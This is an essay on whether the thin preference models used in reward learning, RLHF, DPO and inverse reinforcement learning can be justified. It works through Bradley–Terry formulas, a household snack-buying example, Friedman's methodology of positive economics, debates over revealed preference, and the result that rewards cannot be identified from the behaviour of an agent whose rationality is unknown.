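# Justifying thin models of human preferences in reward learning and value learning

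## Preference models and what makes them thin

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an AI system's objective comes from data about people instead of from a programmer's formula. Engineers collect evidence of what people want, such as their choices between two answers, fit a numerical measure of success to it, and train a system to score highly on that measure. Value learning is the broader project of getting a system to work out, by this or other means, what people value. To infer what people want from what they do, both need a preference model, which is a rule giving the probability that someone chooses or ranks one option above another, given how good each option is for them. The usual rule represents everything that makes an option good by one number and treats the choice of a lower-numbered option as a random error. People value and choose in more complicated ways,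 which raises the question of what could justify using the rule.

### From choices to a trained system

Reward learning exists because objectives are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. This requires a reward function, which gives each outcome or step a number for the robot to maximise, and it is unclear how to build one from the robot's sensor readings. People can still recognise good behaviour, so the researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds.

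One neural network learned from these answers to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour, so that the clips people preferred tended to have higher total rewards. A second network learned by trial and error to maximise the predicted reward. As its behaviour changed, people compared new clips of it, and their answers improved the predictions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

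The data in this loop are only choices. Inferring from "she picked the first clip" that "the first clip has the higher reward" requires an assumption about how people choose, and the preference model contains that assumption. The model has two parts. The reward function (economists would say utility function) represents value, and the choice rule links value to what the person does or says. An engineer can change one without changing the other. Christiano and colleagues changed only the choice rule when they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. They reasoned that raters make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the better clip is.

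### The formulas

The most common choice rule takes its name from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that a person chooses it is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′ on offer

The coefficient β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, every option is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its reward. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. In between, people err, but errors that lose more reward are rarer.

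With two options, A and B, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) surveys the many ways to arrive at this formula.

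Suppose a chatbot gives three answers to a question, and their rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The model then yields these probabilities:

| Comparison | Difference in reward | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Fitting reverses this calculation by inferring rewards from people's choices. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the difference in reward that makes this result most likely is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or very nearly 1. When there are many answers and only a few ratings of each, a neural network estimates the rewards. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula.

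Even perfect comparison data doesn't determine the rewards' zero point or scale. Adding 10 to all three rewards changes no probability, and neither does doubling β while halving every reward. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful rater with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. The formula that Christiano and colleagues fit omits β, which amounts to setting it to one.

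### What the formula takes for granted

The table already contains several substantial claims about people. One is that their preferences are complete. Each option has a number, so the difference between any two options' numbers always gives a probability that one is preferred. That probability is 0.50 both for someone who finds two answers equally good and for someone who cannot compare them. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as incomparable, but left those pairs, which the formula could not represent, out of the data.

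The model also assumes a strong form of transitivity. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, because the odds multiply. A group of raters who preferred A to C only 60% of the time would violate this assumption, even though their majority ranking was transitive. A cycle is a more severe violation. If 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, with equal numbers of ratings for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. It would do the same if raters couldn't tell the answers apart, so the fitted rewards don't show the strong pattern in the data.

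A preference model also puts all considerations on one scale. An answer can be better because it is true, kind, or short, and each advantage counts toward the same reward, so enough brevity makes up for any given falsehood. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, that a preference model at best compresses many dimensions into a single scalar.

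Thin preference models also leave out context, except for what engineers feed into the reward function. For a chatbot, that usually includes the user's prompt but seldom the rater's tiredness or the answers she saw a minute ago. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, lists such effects among scientists who choose papers to review. A reviewer who has already read two similar papers wants a third one less. An exceptional submission makes a decent one look mediocre. A heavy workload lowers tolerance for marginal work. A plain Bradley–Terry model can treat these effects only as noise.

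The assumption with the most formal literature behind it is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. In the example with β = 1, a person who sees all three answers at once picks A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. A is still about 2.7 times as likely as B, just as it was when C was absent. (*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is also the name of a condition on voting rules, under which a new candidate should not change how a group ranks two others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses it in that sense.)

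Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) greatly simplifies a preference model. Without it, a model needs a probability for every possible ordering of the options, and ten answers have 3,628,800 orderings. With IIA, ten numbers are enough. But IIA can give wrong predictions when some options are near-copies of each other. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine a program that guesses a person's favourite pet, in a population split evenly between dog lovers and cat lovers. When the options are "dog" and "cat", half the people choose "dog". If "feline" is added as a third option, half should still choose "dog", while the cat lovers divide between "cat" and "feline". A model with IIA and equal rewards instead gives each option a probability of one third.

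This false assumption can reverse what a system learns. Xu and colleagues collected answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, some from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and some from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. When raters compared answers in pairs and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the fitted reward function gave GPT-4's answers higher scores. When each query instead included one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, the fitted function gave GPT-3.5's answers higher scores, although a large majority still preferred the GPT-4 style. If 70% of people want the GPT-4 style and split their choices evenly among three similar answers, each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the standard method, which uses pairs, so the harm depends a good deal on how engineers set up the comparisons.

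### Where the model enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same loop to language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) describes RLHF as the dominant way of aligning these models with human expectations and values, and notes that its reward model often uses the Bradley–Terry framework. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three phases. Engineers first train the language model on good examples of the task. They then have it produce pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward function to those choices. Finally, they train the model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version from the first phase.

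Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, skips the separate reward function, and it may look as if the preference model goes with it. It does not. For any reward function, the last phase of RLHF has a known best solution, in which the trained model raises the probability of an answer in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Turned around, that relation recovers the reward from the probabilities:

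r(answer) = k · log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The constant k sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. (Rafailov and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward. The resulting formula for people's choices contains only the language model's own probabilities, and one can train on it directly, a shortcut that relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

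Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function a person was pursuing from their behaviour, such as driving a car or moving a robot's arm. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that IRL uses the same model as learning from comparisons, but with a larger set of options. A comparison is a choice between two courses of action, and a demonstration is a choice among all the courses of action the person could have taken. The Boltzmann rule applies to both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan extend the model to corrections, spoken instructions and even the off switch, since a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to let it carry on. They acknowledge that nobody observes the full set of options in such cases, and that a wrong guess about what the person could have done leads to wrong conclusions about what the person wanted.

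How much this matters depends on what the learned reward function is for. The Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts two aims. A narrow learner picks up the subgoals a person is pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. An ambitious learner picks up the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system can exceed human performance by optimising it more capably than people do.

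A system that only imitates a driver can be useful even if it copies her mistakes along with her skill, but a system meant to drive better than she does has to identify which of her actions were mistakes. A Boltzmann choice rule can explain those mistakes only as random error. The reward functions for the backflip and the Atari games each cover a narrow task. A general chatbot's reward function covers a much wider range, though it still scores answers to prompts rather than whole futures.

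### Three senses of thin

Writers call these models thin for at least three different reasons, and a defence against one complaint may not answer another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) contains material for all of them.

A model can be thin in reasons, meaning that it ranks options but contains nothing about why one ranks above another. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. One reader might prefer the first for its metre, another because a child would enjoy it, and a third because the second poem seemed cold. All three would produce the same record, a vote for the first poem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, often with the help of thick concepts such as *cruel*, *honest* and *healthy*, which both describe and evaluate.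 A reward function may well give cruel answers low scores, but it contains no statement that cruelty was the reason.

Psychological thinness concerns the choice rule. The Boltzmann model allows only for errors that scatter around the best option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to decades of findings on systematic errors: people respond to the wording of a choice, stick close to the first number they hear, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Changing β makes a simulated person more or less erratic but cannot reproduce loss aversion.

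A model can also be thin in structure, because it represents value by one number. Some people may hold values they cannot trade off against each other, or may have no settled view about how two goods compare. A single score cannot express either condition, but a list of scores or a range of scores for each option could, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend both as alternatives.

A model can be thin in one of these ways and not in another. An economist could combine a detailed theory of human bias with a single utility number, which would make the model rich in psychology but thin in structure. A model with separate scores for honesty and kindness, plus Boltzmann errors, would be richer in structure but thin in psychology. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents models with several conflicting utilities, and others in which people cannot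 discern small differences, so technical alternatives to a single precise utility exist. None of these additions by itself represents a person's reasons for their preferences. Used without qualification, *thin preference model* means a model that represents what a person values by a single ordering or number and leaves out reasons, context and kinds of value, whether or not those omissions matter.

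### How common thin models are

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far alignment research relies on this picture. They started from four heavily cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that treated human values as a central concern. Two annotators then answered a set of questions about each paper. They found no definition or description of values in 79% of the papers. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, while 9% started from principles. Utility maximisation appeared, explicitly or implicitly, in 87%. They classed the treatment of value as thin in 66% of the papers and thick in 3%.

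The annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles and 84% of the time on utility maximisation, but only 53% of the time on thin against thick, so the 66% figure is a rough estimate. The review also defines thickness more broadly than any of the three senses above, since it draws on anthropology and counts a description as thick when it places values in the life of a society. One of its four seed papers was the paper by Christiano and colleagues. The other three are about training language models to be helpful assistants, and two of those have RLHF in the title or at the centre of the method. Papers that cite such work will tend to use preferences and rewards, so the review is good evidence about research that grew out of RLHF, but weaker evidence about wider thinking on aligning AI with human values.

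Still, most of the papers in that research aim to align systems with human values, do not say what values are, and work with preferences instead. In many cases, the thin model seems to have come with the method, without anyone arguing for it as an account of value.

Smart and colleagues also describe a turn towards what they call "alignment without humans". Papers in their sample use human raters, language models as judges, or a mixture of the two, and a few use simulated people. The researchers who replace human raters give practical reasons for doing so, saying that people are expensive and slow, and may be unreliable about their own preferences. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues were already describing earlier work in which a language model produced preference data about harmlessness and people contributed only a written rubric. By autumn 2026, using AI judgments was ordinary enough that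 a Stanford course (2026) listed reinforcement learning from AI feedback beside RLHF and DPO in its session on alignment in practice. However, the review by Smart and colleagues only covers papers up to 2024, and it can't establish what share of the judgments in the leading companies' current training comes from machines.

Researchers can fit a reward function to an AI judge's choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula they use for human choices. But calling the result a model of human preferences requires assuming, in addition to the formula's own assumptions, that the judge chooses as people would.

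## The dilemma: admit the model is inaccurate, or defend it as a description

An engineer defending a thin preference model can concede that people don't choose the way it assumes, but then she needs another reason to act on the preferences it infers. Or she can claim that the model roughly describes people, but then she needs evidence, and a good deal of psychological research contradicts that claim.

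### Four premises

Researchers have argued for the steps of this dilemma separately. The numbered version is a reconstruction from their work.

1. Reward learning infers a hidden quantity, the reward, from a person's behaviour by way of an assumed preference model.
2. A system should pursue the inferred reward only if that reward stands for what the person values.
3. The inferred reward stands for what the person values only if the preference model is near enough true of that person.
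4. Thin preference models are false of people in known ways.

Premise 1 describes the method. Nobody ever observes human values directly, as Steinhardt and Evans stress in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Premise 2 concerns using an estimate as a goal. Lambert acknowledges in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that using a reward as the target of training presupposes that preferences, rewards and costs converge. Forecasting alone doesn't require this assumption. A supermarket manager who fits a Boltzmann rule to past sales to plan deliveries needs to predict how many bags customers will buy, but she doesn't need to know whether they will be glad they bought them.

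For premise 3, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. They ran two models on her choices. One assumed that she plans optimally apart from random (Boltzmann) noise. The other allowed that she might also be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives immediate costs and pleasures so much extra weight that she keeps putting things off. After six days of delay, the first model gave a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task, while the second never did. Both models had the same data, so their different conclusions about her values came entirely from their assumptions about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise treats modelling people correctly as instrumental in identifying their reward function, and points out that earlier attempts to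 do so assumed that the way people choose stays fixed over time.

Premise 4 has the widest support. The Boltzmann rule leaves out framing effects and loss aversion, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also list short-sightedness and undue optimism. They expect that nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes the true relationship between preferences and behaviour as much more complex than the three most common models in IRL, including the Boltzmann rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. Paul Christiano, who led the work with video clips and backflips, writes in an essay on value learning that humans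 "are not rational agents with some noise on top".

These premises do not prove that the learned reward is worthless, because premise 3 requires only a model that is near enough true, and a model can be that while being false in known ways. They do mean that anyone who accepts premise 4 must explain why a system should act on the reward anyway, and anyone who denies it must provide evidence about people.

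### Crisps and fruit

A woman keeps crisps and fruit in her kitchen. Over several months she eats crisps on 70% of evenings and fruit on 30%. If the reward of fruit is set at 0 and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives crisps a reward of ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

A household system now takes over the shopping and uses this reward function to measure its success. If it buys both snacks and she goes on choosing as before, the average evening is worth 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.59. If it buys only crisps, every evening is worth 0.85, so it stops buying fruit. The size of the gap hardly matters, because if the snacks cost the same, the system would also stop buying fruit if her record were 51% crisps.

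An engineer who defends the model as a description has to say that this is good for her. On that view, crisps are better for the woman every evening, by the same amount, and the system saves her from picking fruit by mistake about twice a week. This account is coherent and testable. If it is right, the evenings when she picks fruit should fall at random, and not more often after a heavy lunch. Moving the crisps to a high shelf should not affect her choices, at least if the reward depends only on the snack. If she also had nuts, the ratio of crisps to fruit should stay at seven to three. She also shouldn't miss the fruit.

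The model's fit is not evidence for any of this, because one adjustable number can reproduce any split between two snacks. The model would have fitted 60% or 95% equally well. Passing the first three tests would not be conclusive either, because a steady habit that she would like to break could also pass them.

If the engineer instead admits that the model doesn't describe the woman accurately, many other things could explain the 70%. She may like variety and want fruit a couple of times a week, so that a week without it is slightly worse for her. She may eat crisps when she comes home tired, and wish she didn't. Or the fruit may run out by Friday. The fitted gap is 0.85 in every case. It then only summarizes what she ate, which is not by itself a reason to buy more of it.

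*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a similar case to introduce a problem with online platforms that optimise for engagement. A guest at a party finishes a bowl of chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes it again, then goes home feeling that they ate too many. The host meant well, but made the mistake of assuming that behaviour in the moment reveals what a person wants.

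The obvious fix is to correct the data, for instance by leaving out the evenings when the woman was tired. Welfare economists similarly exclude choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that nothing in a preference ordering identifies those conditions, so whoever makes the correction has to bring in a judgment from outside. I can't see how more data about snacks would settle whether tiredness is a distortion or whether a tired person's wish for crisps counts as much as a rested person's wish for fruit.

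Better prediction would not answer it either, because a perfect forecast of her evenings would include her mistakes without identifying them as mistakes. Christiano calls the model that identifies mistakes "the main affair".

### The reply that all models are false

Every useful model simplifies, so an engineer might accept premise 4 and see no problem in it. The classic defence of this attitude is the economist Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had complained that businesspeople don't consult schedules of marginal cost and marginal revenue. Friedman replied that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, and that what matters is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which only the accuracy of the theory's predictions can show. He argued that an important theory explains much by little, so it has to ignore most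 of what is going on.

His examples are persuasive. The formula for the distance a body falls, s = ½gt², assumes a vacuum, yet it closely predicts how long a compact ball dropped from a roof takes to land, despite air pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. The leaves on a tree grow as if each one had sought the most sunlight. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had worked out the equations. Similarly, the woman picks her snack as if she compared two numbers and occasionally made a mistake.

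Friedman set limits on this. The formula fails badly for a feather and noticeably for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, and he held that a hypothesis must specify where its formula works. He also judged a theory's errors against the accuracy of its rivals and the resources needed to do better. A thin model could do well by those standards. For forecasting how many bags of crisps the woman will eat next month, an estimate based on 70% of evenings is easy to make and probably decent.

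The shopping system has a different purpose. In Friedman's examples, the fiction is used to predict something observable, such as where the leaves are, and nobody then estimates how much a leaf wants sunlight and acts on the estimate. Reward learning outputs the as-if quantity for a system to act on, and a good forecast of behaviour doesn't guarantee that this quantity is right.

Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a hidden variable may not represent what its label says, even if that label is "the utility function". He imagines inferring how much people value different drinks from data that omit the temperature. People want cold drinks on warm days, so the model may attribute their choices to another feature that happened to coincide with the heat, or estimate more similar values for the drinks so that noise can account for the variation. Steinhardt and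 Evans describe a starker case, in which someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time, but if it then tried to please her, it would find her more boring work.

The other difference is where the system uses the result. Steinhardt gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover, and more data from the same stretch won't improve the fit elsewhere. A reward learner can't easily stay within the situations it learned from. As Hong and colleagues explain, we infer a reward instead of just copying the person so that we can optimise it in environments that may differ from the original one, and some environments amplify small errors in the reward. A kitchen without fruit is a new environment,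 since the woman had both snacks to choose from when the system learned about her.

Maximising also favours options whose scores are too high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a learned reward as a weighted mix of how acceptable an output truly is and a spurious component. If the two have equal weight, an output with a true score of 0.8 and a spurious score of 0.2 gets a learned reward of 0.5, while one with a true score of 0.4 and a spurious score of 1.0 gets 0.7, so the system picks the worse output. The two components may have been correlated in the preference data, which would have made the learned reward look reliable.

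*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that the damage can be severe even with the best possible fit. In its example, a step with a negative reward leads to a large positive reward. People who compare situations by everything that will follow rate the step highly, and the learner uses that rating as the reward for the step itself. The trained system then stays at that step permanently. If the two rewards are −1 and 10 and the example's remaining parameter is 0.1, the best policy has an average reward of 0.75 per period, while the trained system has an average of −1.

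How much harm an inaccurate model causes depends partly on how well a system can pursue its goal. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), then working on safety at Google DeepMind, said that learned rewards were still imperfect but that systems couldn't yet optimise them very well in new situations. She expected the big risks to come when they could.

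None of this rules out false models. Like Friedman, Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions, but he requires it to predict well across many situations that could arise, including those that an intervention would create. In the kitchen example, the model would have to predict what the woman does and says after the fruit is gone. He admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because the data seldom include such situations.

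### Which premise each justification denies

The possible justifications enter the argument at different points.

| Justification | Premise denied | Applied to the crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are shorthand for choices | 1 | The gap of 0.85 only restates the 70% |
| The model is a standard that preferences should meet | 2 | She ought to rank the snacks consistently, even if she doesn't |
| The model is a tool for a limited use | 2 | The system drafts a shopping list, and she can change it |
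| The model's error does no harm | 3 | The gap may be the wrong size, but crisps are still better for her |
| The model is accurate enough | 4 | Her fruit evenings really are close to random slips |

Clarke's *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (2016) defends the shorthand reading. Clarke distinguishes accepting a model, which means being willing to use it, from believing its literal content. A physicist can use the equation for a frictionless plane while believing only that friction is negligible, and an economist can assign preferences while believing only that people's choices follow a certain pattern. On this reading, the economist makes no claim about a hidden quantity and so can't be wrong about one. But Clarke defends this reading only for descriptive economics, not for policy, and a system that decides what to buy needs more than a description of people's choices.

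*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) gives some support to treating the model as a standard. It argues that people are reasonably good at defining axioms of rationality but rather bad at following them. But it proposes aligning systems with the axioms instead of with observed behaviour, which is little help to an engineer whose evidence is a record of what people chose.

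Some errors are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a wrong β, which only rescales the reward. If the woman's β is 2 rather than 1, the true gap is 0.42 and crisps still have the higher reward. Missing her taste for variety is a different kind of error, because a rescaled reward would still leave out the fruit.

The case for limited use depends on what the ratings are for and on the scope of the task. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority as models of what annotators contribute, and recommends that designers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the most suitable model for each. On scope, Christiano thinks a simple error model can be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.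 A shopping list that the woman can edit is closer to the driving task.

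## What a preference model describes, and why choices cannot settle it

An engineer who claims that a thin preference model describes people has to say what the reward function corresponds to in a person. It could be a pattern in the person's choices, or something in the person's mind that leads to those choices. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1930s.

### Preferences as patterns in choice

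In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility, which many of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. He instead assumed that a person who chooses one batch of goods over another does not also choose the second over the first. Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (*Ergo*, 2024) how this programme ended up bringing utility back. Houthakker showed in 1950 that if a person's choices meet somewhat stronger conditions, some utility function fits them, and Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct one from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit utility functions to choices from some menus and use them to predict choices from others, which is close to what reward learning does.

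"Revealed preference theory" refers both to this research and to the philosophical claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of the claim in *The case for mindless economics* (2008). Dietrich and List write in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) that Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test theories only against choices, and that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices. On this view, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

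Johanna Thoma's more recent defence starts from how detailed a preference ranking must be to be consistent. In her example, which Beck discusses at length, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste. The next day she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and coffee makes her nervous. A ranking that fits both choices needs entries such as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma argues that ordinary desires are much less detailed, and that people seldom form such specific comparisons before they choose. An economist's preference ranking therefore looks more like a summary of behaviour than a state of mind. She also sees an advantage in treating the mind as a black box, because economists then don't have to rely on any particular psychological theory.

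Beck replies that a preference can be whatever mechanism in the woman produces coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she is not conscious of all of it. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. It also leaves the details in the black box, but it commits the economist to a claim about the mechanism. If he has only watched the woman on quiet days, "She always prefers coffee" summarises his records perfectly but is wrong about the mechanism. A reward learner is in the same position whenever it applies a reward function to a situation that its data did not cover.

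Beliefs are a further problem for the pattern view. In *Preferences*, Guala describes two men who go to the same pizzeria, Vincent because he likes it best and Tony because he thinks the one he prefers is closed. Nobody can tell their preferences apart without knowing their beliefs, and inferring their beliefs from their behaviour requires knowing their preferences. Thoma responds by including beliefs in the description of the options. A feature belongs in the description if the person would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present. Beck objects that the obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that she cares about it, so the rule reintroduces her motives. Guala rejects both sides of the debate. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and that very different mechanisms can produce, including a committee's deliberations.

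Clarke's shorthand reading is more modest than Gul and Pesendorfer's. Suppose Eve would choose lobster whenever it is on the menu, and steak whenever there is steak but no lobster. On Clarke's reading, an economist who writes that Eve prefers lobster to steak and steak to salad is only reporting what she would choose, including from menus she will never see. Clarke doesn't claim that anyone can observe such facts without relying on psychology, and he agrees that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns of choice. He wants to protect economic theory from misguided psychological criticism, such as the complaint that people don't have rankings in their heads.

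Clarke's definition gives an odd result for the woman who eats crisps on 70% of evenings and fruit on 30%. In his technical sense, someone weakly prefers one option to another if there is at least one circumstance in which she would choose the first when both are available. The woman meets that condition in both directions, so unless her tastes change from evening to evening, the shorthand for her record is that she is indifferent. An engineer could instead use the shorthand to express frequencies, as the fitted gap of 0.85 does, or divide the options more finely, into "crisps when tired" and so on.

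All of these descriptions can be accurate, but none of them gives meaning to the claim that she chose wrongly. If her preference is the pattern in her choices, the fruit evenings belong to it as much as the crisps evenings do. The rarer choice counts as an error under the Boltzmann rule, but on this reading "error" only means "rarer", so a system that stops buying fruit is not correcting a mistake.

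*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) contains a technical version of the same distinction. When people do not choose as the model assumes, the reward it implies is still well defined but may differ from their actual reward.

### Preferences as states of mind

Mentalism is the view that preferences are real states of mind that cause choices. Dietrich and List defend it by separating a theory's evidence from its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Choices can likewise be evidence of preferences without being preferences. Dietrich and List also argue that economists should accept preferences and beliefs for the same reason physicists accept electrons, at least provisionally: their best theories need them. The best theories of economic decisions need something that plays the role of preferences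 and beliefs.

That argument gives thin models limited support, because it applies only to the best available theory, and only while nobody has independent reasons to doubt that theory. Psychologists have given plenty of reasons to doubt that people choose by the Boltzmann rule. An engineer can therefore accept that people have real preferences and still deny that a thin model correctly describes them.

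Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest shows what mentalism adds. At home, the guest takes larger apples over smaller ones. At a party with a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one, and when the large one is gone, the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits these choices. The guest could be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or ranking apples together with the situations in which they are offered. The difference matters because a host who knew that the guest was only being polite could hand over the large apple. Dietrich and List point out that choices alone cannot separate these explanations, but they think that one explanation may still be right, and that honest answers to questions or behaviour in other settings could help to show which.

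The mentalist also has to say which state of mind counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three things that people mean by preferring one option: a disposition to choose it, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. The woman who eats crisps may like them more but judge fruit better. Daniel Hausman defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations, or rankings that take into account everything the person considers relevant. Beck observes that on Hausman's view people never choose against their preferences. That leaves false beliefs as the main source of mistakes, and she has none about crisps. To count her choice of crisps on a tired evening as a mistake, an engineer needs a state that can differ from what she chooses, such as liking or considered judgment, but such a state is harder to infer from her behaviour.

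### Behaviour as the product of two unknowns

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how much harder. (Other papers usually cite the result as Armstrong and Mindermann.) They split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives what she wants. The planner p turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and lapses. They call her behaviour, meaning what she would do in every situation, her policy π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if applying one to the other produces it:

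p(R) = π

The learner in this set-up already knows the human's whole policy, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing from further observation. It only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Suppose, to keep the example small, that the woman eats crisps whenever she is tired and fruit whenever she is rested, without exception. At least five pairs fit:

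| What she wants | How she chooses | What a system serving that want would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps when tired, fruit when rested | Picks the best option | Both, as now |
| Fruit when tired, crisps when rested | Picks the worst option | The opposite of her usual snack |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |
| Fruit every evening | Picks the best when rested, the handiest when tired | Only fruit |
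| Crisps every evening | Picks the best when tired, obeys a diet rule when rested | Only crisps |

In general, any reward function R is compatible with any policy π. The proof uses a planner p that ignores its input and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R, as in the "nothing in particular" row.

This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the standard problem ill-posed because many reward functions can yield the same behaviour. But when a person chooses optimally, much of that ambiguity is harmless, such as where zero is set, and watching her in enough different environments removes much of the rest. If nobody knows how rational she is, no number of environments is enough to resolve the ambiguity. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier result about regret,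 the reward a system loses by not following the best policy. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

The case of opposite rewards is the most troubling. Say that fruit is worth 1 to the woman on a rested evening and crisps 0. If she maximises reward, she takes the fruit. Now reverse the signs, so that fruit is worth −1 and crisps 0, and suppose that she minimises reward. She takes the fruit again, because −1 is the lowest number available. The same holds for every planner and every reward function. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

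−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who competently maximises R behaves in every situation exactly like a person who wants to maximise −R but just as consistently minimises it. If a system wrongly attributes −R to the first person and competently maximises it, the system would give her the worst outcomes as measured by R.

The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry. Its probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, so reversing both signs changes none of them. A reward gap of 0.85 in favour of crisps with β = 1 predicts crisps on 70% of evenings, and so does a gap of 0.85 in favour of fruit with β = −1. Engineers who use thin models rule out the second explanation by assuming that β is positive, which is very reasonable but not something they learned from anyone's choices.

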